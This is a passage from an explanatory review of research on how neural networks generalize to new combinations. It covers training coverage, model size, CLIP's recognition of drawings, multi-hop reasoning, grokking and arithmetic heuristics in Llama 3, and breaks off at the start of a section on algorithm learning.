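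A second factor, module coverage, affected even the models that wrote out intermediate steps. Coverage is how closely training matches the test in how often each module appears in each position and next to each other module. For example, "sort" might often come first in the test but rarely in training. The researchers measured the mismatch in positions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence grew. Listing the modules in a training set is therefore not enough to judge its coverage.

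The researchers also tested equivalence in a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B. They trained it further to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several implementations of each function. Accuracy on held-out programs rose substantially when the training set included other implementations of the same functions, but hardly rose otherwise. Replacing function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The programs differed in many uncontrolled ways, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

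### What the account assumes about the learner

The weak version is unusually easy to test because anyone with the training data can calculate its k-coverage before training a model. This version explains why variety mattered more than volume in Moisio and colleagues' COGS experiment, because new words in old sentence patterns give little evidence about which structures are interchangeable. It also explains why training on "A is B" may not help a model with "B is A", since swapping interchangeable parts doesn't turn one into the other.

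The definition has to be loosened to apply to COGS. Chang and colleagues require equivalent fragments to produce identical answers, but swapping "cat" for "hedgehog" in a COGS sentence changes the logical formula, so a learner must also recognise the corresponding change in the formula. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that the large differences in accuracy between COGS tasks reflect deep properties of the tasks. One such property could be how easily swaps can turn training sentences into test sentences, but nobody seems to have calculated coverage for COGS.

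The coverage account also depends on k, which the training data alone doesn't determine. Coverage at k = 1 was complete with a quarter of the examples that the GPT-2 models needed, so the models behaved like learners with a higher k, which require more evidence. If larger models required less, they would generalize further from the same data, and the coverage account would start to resemble the algorithm account. The two-hop exponents give no sign of this, because a lower k means a lower exponent in the theorem, and the measured exponent rose slightly with model size.

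The zero scores on random lookup tables are a more serious problem. Suppose module A turns the letter p into q, and module B turns r into q. "A on p" and "B on r" must lead to the same answer whatever module comes next. If training shows them agreeing when module C comes second, and also shows B on r followed by D, a learner can work out A on p followed by D by substitution. Pruthi and colleagues trained on 80% of all sequences, so substitution should have worked for nearly every held-out pair of modules. Yet models trained only on final outputs got none of them right. An answer counted as correct only if all six letters were, which could hide some partial success, but a learner that made every available substitution would have scored close to 100%.

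The models may have learned a separate lookup table for each pair of modules. These tables would fit the training data perfectly without representing the letter in between, but they would not help with a new pair. Broad coverage makes substitution possible, but a model will use it only if training happens to find that solution rather than another that also fits the data.

A learner might also generalize beyond coverage. If the training data stated separately that Orla Venn's aunt is Petra Solm and that Petra Solm was born in 1931, a model that chained the two lookups could answer the uncovered question of when Orla Venn's aunt was born. The definition of k-coverage doesn't count these facts, because it compares only complete inputs of the same length. Chang and colleagues accept that such mechanisms exist and designed their random tables to exclude them. Their experiments therefore show how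 far a model can generalize by substitution alone, while natural language usually allows other mechanisms as well.

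## What happens when training coverage and model size are varied separately?

Several groups have varied training coverage with model size held fixed, or the reverse, in artificial tasks and in image recognition.

### How to set up the comparison

Let A(N, D, C) be a trained model's accuracy on held-out combinations, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and C is the set of combinations that appear in those examples. A data-controlled scaling study measures A while changing only one of the three. Raising N alone tests whether size helps by itself. Raising D alone adds more examples of the same combinations, such as more pictures of red squares. Expanding C alone replaces some of those pictures with pictures of new combinations, such as blue squares.

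The simplest way to hold out combinations is to choose them at random, usually provided that every part still appears somewhere in training. A harsher rule removes every combination that contains a particular part. Each model also has to fit its training data. Otherwise, a small model may fail on new combinations only because it never learned the ones in training.

### Tasks built from modules

Redhardt and colleagues varied both coverage and size on artificial tasks, each combining K of M possible modules. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32.

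In the main experiment, each module is a random 16-by-16 table of weights. A task turns an input x, a list of 16 numbers, into

y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx)

where the sum runs over the task's active modules, Θₖ is the weight table of module k, and zₖ is its strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a fixed table that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to output y. It is an ordinary feed-forward network with no built-in notion of modules. Its score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

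The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks, and up to 99.9% in one experiment. Networks generalized better when a smaller share was held out and when there were more tasks in total. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The share held out is therefore a poor measure of difficulty on its own. Holding out 99% leaves five or six training tasks if there are 560 in total, but about 9,000 if there are 906,192, and each module then appears in roughly 1,700 of them.

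In this experiment, "more data" means more distinct tasks, which increases C. The researchers drew fresh inputs throughout training, so the networks never ran short of examples of the training tasks. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feed-forward networks.

Redhardt and colleagues varied model size by widening the hidden layers and by using either two or four of them. Larger networks generalized better as long as there were enough training tasks, even though extra capacity makes it easier to memorize the training tasks one by one.

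The form of the task description made only a modest difference. The researchers tried six, including a sentence that named the modules, a scrambled numerical code, and a set of worked examples that named no modules. With 16 modules and 3 per task, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six, but some descriptions required larger networks. Size may therefore have helped partly by making it easier to identify which modules a task used. The results were similar in a grid world where each task combined several preferences, although accuracy was 92% with simple descriptions and 82–84% with scrambled ones.

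The proof that neurons need to grow only linearly in M works by building a suitable network by hand. The network first adds up the active modules' weights, which is the only step that depends on M. It then has to multiply the combined weights by x, and a ReLU network can't multiply two numbers exactly. It can use the identity

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

and approximate each square with short straight lines. The number of lines depends on the permitted error ε and not on the number of modules. The whole network needs on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons. The experiments suggest that training often finds a solution of this general kind when coverage is good.

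### Missing and isolated modules

Redhardt and colleagues found two failures of training coverage that more training on the same tasks could not repair. When they removed every task containing a particular module, the networks could not handle that module in the test. The networks also generalized poorly when every module appeared in training but the modules were split into two groups, and modules from different groups were never combined.

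A larger network would not reliably solve the problem of isolated groups. Two different sets of modules can produce identical answers on every training task but different answers on tasks that mix the groups. The training data then doesn't determine the right answers on the mixed tasks, so a network of any size could fit the data perfectly and still get those tasks wrong. To avoid this, shared modules must link all the training tasks, leaving no group isolated.

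Uneven module frequency hurt generalization less. Networks generalized well when a few modules were much more common than the rest, but noticeably worse when a few modules were very rare, each appearing in a single training task. A network can memorize a module's effect in one task without learning how the module behaves in others.

### More images or more combinations?

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh varied the amount of data and its variety separately in image recognition. Their networks had to name two properties of a picture, such as an object's colour and shape. Each property has n possible values, and the training data pairs each value with k values of the other property (this k is unrelated to the one in k-coverage). Training therefore includes nk of the n² possible pairs, and the test uses the rest.

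When each property had three values and each value was paired with two values of the other property in training, networks trained from scratch recognized familiar pairs almost perfectly but often failed on new ones. The drop in accuracy varied widely by property. It was about 78% for naming a coloured digit but only 3% for naming the orientation of one set of shapes. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its test score, so these figures may understate the drops.

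Quadrupling the number of training images barely helped, and accuracy on new pairs remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But this experiment used k = 1, so every red object might be a square and every blue one a circle. A network could then name both properties correctly by looking only at the colour. More images of the same pairs could not correct this, because colour and shape never varied separately in the training data. The experiment shows that more images can't make up for missing combinations, but it provides little evidence about whether they help when coverage is better.

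Accuracy rose when Uselis and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and increased k. It also rose when they increased n and set k to n − 1, which they interpret as a benefit of having more values to learn. But this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of n, because the share of pairs in training also rises, from two thirds at n = 3 to nine tenths at n = 10.

The networks' internal representations changed as coverage grew. When training included fewer than about 10% of pairs, even a classifier trained afterwards on all pairs could not reliably identify the two properties from the network's activations. Between 25% and 75%, such a classifier could identify both properties perfectly, but the network's accuracy on new pairs was only 60–80%. Above 75%, the representation became largely additive, and accuracy on new pairs exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

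In an additive representation, the list of numbers for a red square is the sum of one list for "red" and another for "square". This makes new combinations easy to work out:

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that two partners per value are enough to classify every unseen pair, provided the representation is perfectly additive and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent. With only one partner per value, the sum above can't be completed because there is no "blue circle" to subtract. Redhardt and colleagues' isolated groups lack the same kind of link.

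The proof assumes an additive representation, but the networks trained from scratch usually needed far more than two partners per value to develop one. To see whether pretraining on large image collections had produced one, the researchers tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, and DINO, a family of Meta models that learn from images alone. They estimated a list for each value from two partners, then used the lists to classify the remaining pairs. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property. CLIP did best on colours and DINO's second version on shapes, but no model was accurate on everything. When the researchers instead trained small classifiers on the models' activations, accuracy on new pairs still rose with the number of training pairs.

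In a related result, Redhardt and colleagues found that a linear decoder could identify a task's modules from the activations of networks that generalized well, but less well from those that generalized badly. This was true even when the input listed the modules, so the networks that generalized badly must have lost the information in later layers. Four image generators showed a similar but weaker correlation on prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes". These are correlations, and neither group changed the representation directly to see whether generalization improved.

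### CLIP and the missing drawings

CLIP recognizes drawings of objects much better than older models trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. It learned from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them drawings. Two experiments retrained CLIP on filtered versions of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and appear to reach opposite conclusions about how much training on drawings matters.

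In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed images from CLIP's training data that closely resembled test images. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar still. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%. The researchers concluded that close matches explained little of CLIP's advantage.

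Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (drawings, paintings and similar graphics) or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train a classifier. They set its threshold so that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural really were, which left 57 million. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. Accuracy with different training sets of 57 million images was:

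| Training set | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. When the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, models trained without renditions still scored only about 0.4 times as high on most rendition tests as models trained with them. More natural images raised the scores of both kinds of model but did not close the gap between them.

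The two experiments removed different things. At least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 training set were still renditions after filtering. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the filter might have deleted similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. CLIP could then have combined a familiar style with a familiar animal. The 2024 filter removed the style itself, so CLIP had far fewer examples of it to combine with familiar animals.

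Both results fit the weak version of the coverage account, in which a model recombines parts it has seen. They are hard to reconcile with the strong version, since CLIP lost only about five points when the closest matches to the test images were removed from its training data. But the 2023 filter didn't guarantee that every tested combination was new, because a sketch of a dog could stay in the training data if it looked different enough from the test image.

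Some transfer from photographs to drawings probably occurs. The model trained only on natural images scored well above chance on renditions, and models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. A classifier with 98% precision could still have let through about a million unsuitable images, which may account for some of the apparent transfer. Both experiments retrained CLIP at a single model size, so they don't directly test whether a larger model would transfer more.

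### How the data requirement grows with the number of hops

A model can need much more training data when questions take more reasoning steps. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on invented people and relations, then asked questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training set contained every individual fact and a random selection of the questions with their answers. The model had to answer the remaining questions without a chain of thought.

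In the larger version of the task, each question starts from one of 100 people and follows a chain of relations. There are 20 possible relations at each hop, so every extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. The table gives the smallest training set the researchers found sufficient for at least 80% accuracy. The last column is for models trained on shorter questions first.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Needed with shorter questions first |
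|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | n/a |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100,000 |

With half as many training questions, the models scored only about 5% on three hops and 6% on four. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is plausible but rests on three data points. They did not try smaller training sets for two hops, so two hops may need fewer than 20,000 questions. The number of examples needed grew about tenfold with each hop, though still more slowly than the number of possible combinations, as in Redhardt and colleagues' tasks.

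The researchers attribute this to the number of relation combinations rather than the length of the chain. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough again. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with the first two relations fixed, a model could memorize the result of those two steps for each of the 100 people, leaving an ordinary two-hop question.

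The order of training had a large effect. Models that learned two-hop questions first, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. Models that had the same shorter questions mixed in from the start needed 2 million, with the same total number of training steps. Yao and colleagues found that the staged models first learned to look up the early people in a chain, then built the later lookups on those. A measure of coverage that depends only on the training set's contents can't explain a twentyfold difference caused by the order of training.

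The requirement persisted in GPT-2 models as large as 770 million parameters and in models that started from GPT-2's pretrained weights.

Yao and colleagues also examined depth. In a model that had learned four-hop questions, swapping in information about the first intermediate person affected the answer mainly in the first layer, and later people mattered in progressively deeper layers. They prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer whose attention doesn't depend on the starting person needs at least

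L ≥ h / (8pdH)

layers to answer h-hop questions, where p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width and H is the number of attention heads per layer. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem establishes that depth must eventually grow, but it places no practical limit on questions with four hops.

### Why size helped in one experiment and not in another

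Larger networks generalized better in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, whereas the data exponent in Chang and colleagues' two-hop task hardly changed with model size. These results are compatible, partly because the two studies measured different quantities. Redhardt and colleagues fixed the training tasks and measured accuracy. If a bigger model needed half as many examples at every task size, accuracy would rise, but the exponent, which describes how the number of examples needed grows with task size, would stay the same.

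The models also differed greatly in size. Redhardt and colleagues' standard network had about 3 million parameters, and they also tested much smaller ones, some of which were probably too small to represent the general solution. Chang and colleagues' smallest model was about twenty times the size of that standard network and had to learn two tables with a few thousand entries each, so it probably had enough capacity.

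The most important difference between the studies is what limited the learner. Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks unlimited examples of each training task and a description of the modules involved, so once the training tasks covered the modules well, network capacity could become the main constraint. Chang and colleagues' models had to infer random table entries from a limited number of answers, and a larger model can't guess a random entry any better than a small one.

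A counting argument limits how much a larger model could help. With n tokens, the two tables have about n² entries each, and each training answer provides at most one token's worth of information. Any learner therefore needs roughly 2n² examples to determine both tables, so its data requirement must grow at least with the square of the number of tokens. With 50 tokens, the minimum is about 5,000 examples, so a better learner could need up to three quarters less data than the models did at that scale.

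### From small tasks to large language models

Small synthetic experiments are good at disproving general claims. Redhardt and colleagues' networks show that a model can generalize to new combinations without built-in compositional structure. Their experiments with isolated modules show that some gaps persist at any model size unless the data changes or the model happens to favour the right solution. These conclusions don't depend on how closely the tasks resemble language.

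The numbers are much less likely to carry over. Yao and colleagues' models needed at least an eighth of all possible three-hop questions in training, and web text surely contains a far smaller share of the possible three-hop questions about the world. Yet Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of Greenblatt's three-hop questions without writing out steps. Real facts are less random than invented ones. Ordinary text also probably contains many more simple combinations than complex ones, which may work a little like Yao and colleagues' staged training. Nobody has tested whether either difference explains Gemini's result.

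Coverage is also harder to measure outside the laboratory. Redhardt and colleagues could count modules because they had created them, and they note that the process behind real data is mostly unknown. The 2024 CLIP experiment was possible because people can usually tell a drawing from a photograph. No comparable method exists for labeling every fact, grammatical pattern and reasoning step in a web corpus.

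Natural data is also very uneven. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairings they checked in LAION, such as "melted apple", rarely or never appeared. Redhardt and colleagues' results on rare modules suggest that such gaps would matter. But their modules were all equally difficult and had no meanings a network could use to infer how a rare one behaves.

These controlled experiments are also limited by model size. Their largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters, while some of the open models in the two-hop tests have hundreds of times as many. If the ability to generalize from sparse coverage appears only in much larger models, these experiments could not have detected it.

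## Do larger models learn more general algorithms?

The algorithm account depends on three premises: a general procedure takes less capacity than a table of answers, training favours whichever solution takes less capacity, and larger models find that solution more reliably. Experiments on small networks trained on modular arithmetic support the first two. Researchers have tested the third much less, and some findings from inside large language models are evidence against it.

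### What a general procedure saves

In Chang and colleagues' two-hop task with 50 tokens, a single table that lists the answer to every three-token input has 50³ = 125,000 entries. A network that works out the hidden value first needs only 50² = 2,500 entries for each of the two steps, or 5,000 in total. With n tokens and h hops, the single table has n^(h+1) entries and the component tables have hn² in total. A third hop would enlarge the single table to 6.25 million entries, but the component tables to only 7,500.

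The saving is smaller in practice, because a network only has to memorize its training examples. Chang and colleagues' models needed about 20,000 examples, or four times the number of component entries rather than 25 times. With fewer than 5,000 examples, memorizing them would take fewer entries than the general solution. The count also omits what the network needs to pass the hidden value from one table to the other.

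The count also gives no reason to expect larger models to do better. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Each table entry holds log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so all 125,000 entries would fit in roughly 350,000 parameters. Chang and colleagues' smallest model had 68 million parameters. If networks generalized only because they ran out of room to memorize, small networks would generalize best. Like Redhardt and colleagues' linear bound, the count doesn't explain why a network with enough room to memorize the table would learn the compact solution instead.

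### From memorizing to generalizing

Some networks first memorize their training data, answering every training example correctly but failing on new ones. After much more training, they replace the memorized solution with one that generalizes. Researchers call this grokking.

The best-understood case is addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

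Coverage by substitution can't explain this success. Two different numbers never give the same answer when added to the same third number, so no two numbers in the training data are interchangeable. By Chang and colleagues' definition, the training set therefore covers only the examples it contains.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network does instead. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then uses trigonometric identities to combine the two points into one at the angle w(a + b), and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

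cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single frequency w, some wrong answers score almost as well, but the network adds up the scores for five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

To check that the network relied on this procedure, the researchers removed parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, and keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%.

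The general procedure developed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorized. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

### Why training can favour the general circuit

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why weight decay would favour the general solution. In the paper, a "circuit" is an internal mechanism that produces answers, and it is efficient if it can make the network confident using small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while a general circuit already handles the new examples. Above some critical dataset size, the general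 circuit is therefore more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The switch comes late because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

Measurements on modular addition were consistent with this. Networks that had to memorize random answers needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, while networks that used the trigonometric circuit did not.

The researchers also predicted that grokking could run in reverse. They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on only part of the same data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, and the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The networks had lost a general procedure even though it gave the right answer to every remaining example. This is good evidence that training favours whichever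 solution is more efficient for the current training data.

But "cheaper" here means having smaller weights, not fewer table entries. The explanation is also incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. It also assumes that a task has only two kinds of solution, memorizing and general. Their main experiments varied dataset size, not network size, so they don't show whether a larger network would switch sooner or more often.

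### Does size make the general circuit more likely?

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, come closest to testing this. They trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. The tasks were modular addition, with 100 arbitrary tokens standing for the numbers, and deciding how two such tokens compare in a hidden order. They trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs for each task. All but the smallest model had 16 layers, so the models differed in size mostly by width.

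Only the larger models grokked modular addition, and only when the examples were frequent. At the highest rate, about a thousand examples per batch, a full training run would have shown each pair roughly 10,000 times. The researchers intervened on models that had learned the task to find where those models represented the trigonometric procedure's frequencies, then looked for the same frequencies in other models. Larger models acquired them faster, and models that had them were usually accurate on new pairs. The interventions support the claim that successful models use these frequencies, but the comparison between sizes is correlational.

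Although the small models failed, they probably had enough parameters for the circuit. Nanda and colleagues' whole network had only about 230,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, far fewer than the smallest OLMo model. But the OLMo models had to learn web text at the same time.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of this competition with a simplified model. Each task consists of features, and a feature's value to the network is its strength multiplied by the task's frequency. A network of width N ends up with the N most valuable features. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have values of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.05. A network of width four therefore retains none of the rare task's features, however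 long it trains, but a network of width five retains the first one.

Small networks in these simulations learned something from each batch of rare examples, but updates for common tasks erased it before the next batch arrived, while larger networks kept enough of it to build on. The OLMo models showed a similar pattern on the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the neurons most important to the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, those updates had almost no effect on what the neurons had learned.

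This supports the algorithm account, because larger models learned a procedure that worked on new pairs from the same data. But the frequency of a task also mattered, and the researchers suggest that adding examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. They also tested only two very simple tasks, and don't claim that interference is the only reason larger models do better.

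Chance also affects which solution a model finds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), models of the same size could succeed or fail at a task depending on the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. The tasks included tests on longer inputs and tests of grammatical generalization. A sudden improvement with size could therefore reflect a gradual rise in the share of seeds that succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns a task required. If larger models are mainly more likely to succeed, researchers who train only one model of each size could mistake a lucky seed for an effect of size.

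Few studies seem to have traced the mechanism for one task across language models of several sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) did so for sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom handed the ticket to", which the model should continue with "Anna". Models of very different sizes used a similar procedure, although larger models used more components. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared how concentrated circuits were in two families of models, and found that the type of attention mattered more than the number of parameters. But concentration only describes how many components a circuit uses, so a concentrated circuit is not necessarily general.

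A larger model may also develop a new mechanism. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question, a task a 7-billion-parameter model could not do. The circuit in Chinchilla doesn't show how the smaller model chose its answers.

### Arithmetic in pretrained language models

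Arithmetic has exact general procedures, so it is a good place to check whether large models learn them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, instead found a "bag of heuristics" in Llama 3 8B. Each heuristic is a narrow rule that a group of neurons carries out. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. The combined effect of these rules can identify 158, although no single rule does.

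The researchers located the relevant neurons by replacing each neuron's activity with its activity on a different prompt and checking how the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. For each of the four arithmetic operations, 91% of these neurons fitted a heuristic that the researchers could describe.

They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where that heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more. When the model made mistakes, it usually had enough relevant heuristics, but together they gave too little support to the right answer.

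Llama 3 70B gave similar results, so a nearly ninefold increase in size did not replace the heuristics with a single procedure. Training longer didn't either, at least in Pythia 6.9B. Its heuristics already produced most of its accuracy at the earliest checkpoint where it did arithmetic well, and they developed gradually from there, with no sign of the switch that happens in grokking.

In their explanation, Varma and colleagues assume there are no intermediate solutions like these heuristics, which work on sums the model never memorized but not on all sums. Training also puts much less pressure on a language model to perfect its arithmetic than on a network trained only on arithmetic, because sums make up a small part of the language model's data. Whether enough heuristics would amount to an algorithm is a separate question.

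This evidence is limited because the researchers chose the categories of heuristic themselves and tested only numbers small enough to fit in a single token. Column-by-column addition depends on separating the digits, so models that process one digit at a time might add differently.

An unsuitable method of analysis can also make a simple algorithm look complicated. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a more complicated method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from analysing the networks with frequencies suited to addition. Modulo 113, every number except zero is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents: 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵. When the analysis used frequencies based on these exponents, it found that the network used only a few of them and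 was reducing multiplication to addition.

Results on longer sums are weaker evidence against a single procedure. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on sums of two numbers, each one to eight digits long. For each combination of lengths, they measured how much each attention head (one part of an attention module) contributed to the answer. Different heads were important for sums of equal-length numbers, sums with a single-digit number, and all other sums. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and their order also mattered.

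Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses different algorithms for different types of sum, but a single algorithm could use different heads to read numbers of different lengths. They also left out the feed-forward networks, which had more influence than attention heads in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments. They tested only one model, so their results don't show whether a larger one would be more consistent.

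### When extra size makes reasoning worse

Extra capacity can also help a model memorize. Wang, Tan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on facts such as "A is B's father", then tested them on facts that followed from the training data but did not appear in it, such as "A is C's grandfather". The models had to choose among ten answers without writing out any steps. One dataset had about 310,000 facts from Freebase, a real database, and the others were synthetic.

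Larger models always fitted the training facts better, but after long training, the error on new facts fell as models grew, then rose again. The larger models could still match the best reasoning result if training stopped early enough, but they overfitted if it continued. This U-shaped pattern was clear when random numbers replaced the names of people and relations, and noisier when the facts were ordinary sentences.

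The researchers define the optimal size as the smallest that can reach the best result. They predict it from a measure of how complicated the network of facts is to search:

H = Nₑ(log λ + Hᵣ)

Here Nₑ is the number of entities, λ measures how quickly the number of possible paths grows with their length, and Hᵣ is the average uncertainty about which type of relation comes next on a random path. In the synthetic data, the optimal model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of H, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The fit was fairly good (R² = 0.85), and the Freebase data fell close to the line.

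On this evidence, a model needs enough capacity to reason over its data, but extra capacity gives no further benefit. This seems to conflict with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks generalized better. But their networks received fresh inputs throughout training, while Wang, Tan and colleagues' models saw the same facts repeatedly, so extra capacity was more likely to go into memorizing those facts. Wang, Tan and colleagues measured only accuracy and loss, so they can't tell whether the overfitted models had lost a general procedure or never learned one.

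### What size alone has changed

With the data held fixed, greater width has helped models learn a general procedure for a task that narrower models failed to learn at all. But none of these experiments shows what the algorithm account claims, that a larger model uses a general procedure where a smaller one relies on heuristics. The two Llama 3 models suggest that heuristics can persist despite a large increase in size. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 90% could therefore come from better heuristics, and only examining both models' internal mechanisms could rule that out.

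## Are interpolation and algorithm learning different explanations?

Whether interpolation and algorithm learning conflict as explanations depends on how the terms are defined, and both have several meanings. Debates about generalization often ask whether a network interpolates between its training examples or has learned an algorithm, which leaves no room for cases like Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. The model relies on a bag of heuristics that is more than a store of memorized sums but is not a procedure for adding.

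### Three senses of interpolation

"Interpolation" can describe at least three relations between a new input and the training data:

- *Hull interpolation*: the input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, which means that it is a weighted average of them. On a map, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the training points.
- *Neighbour interpolation*: the input lies close to a training example in the model's own representation, the lists of numbers in one of its layers.
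- *Substitution*: a chain of swaps that the data supports connects the input to a training example, as in Chang and colleagues' k-coverage.

Hull interpolation almost never happens with high-dimensional data. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and each added dimension supplies more directions. A related reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that the volume of a high-dimensional object concentrates near its boundary. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains 3% of its volume in three dimensions and more than 99.99% in a thousand dimensions.

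Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. This figure is only a rough guide because the theorem describes the limit of large d, but even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

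The researchers found the same pattern inside a trained image classifier, which represents each picture with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90–95% of test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two collections of photographs. Since such classifiers can match or beat people, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes. For text, it is uninformative if each possible token at each position has its own coordinate, because every sequence is then a corner of the input space and no corner is a weighted average of other corners.

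Interpolation can require many training points even if pictures vary in only a few ways, such as lighting and pose. When Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve, the number needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that they measured in the wrong coordinates. If position is measured along the curve, any point between two training points is inside their hull.

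To find such coordinates, he compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 numbers to eight, and even to four. The classifiers kept their accuracy, and nearly all test pictures then lay inside the hull. So whether a model interpolates in this sense depends on the coordinates a researcher chooses.

Bonnasse-Gahot also compared hull membership with neighbour interpolation. With 16 numbers, about half the test pictures were inside the hull, but distance to the nearest training picture better predicted whether the network classified a picture correctly. This suggests that closeness matters more than hull membership, at least for small networks and ordinary test pictures. It doesn't show that closeness causes success, since an oddly drawn digit is both far from other digits and hard to read.

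### Two criteria for having learned an algorithm

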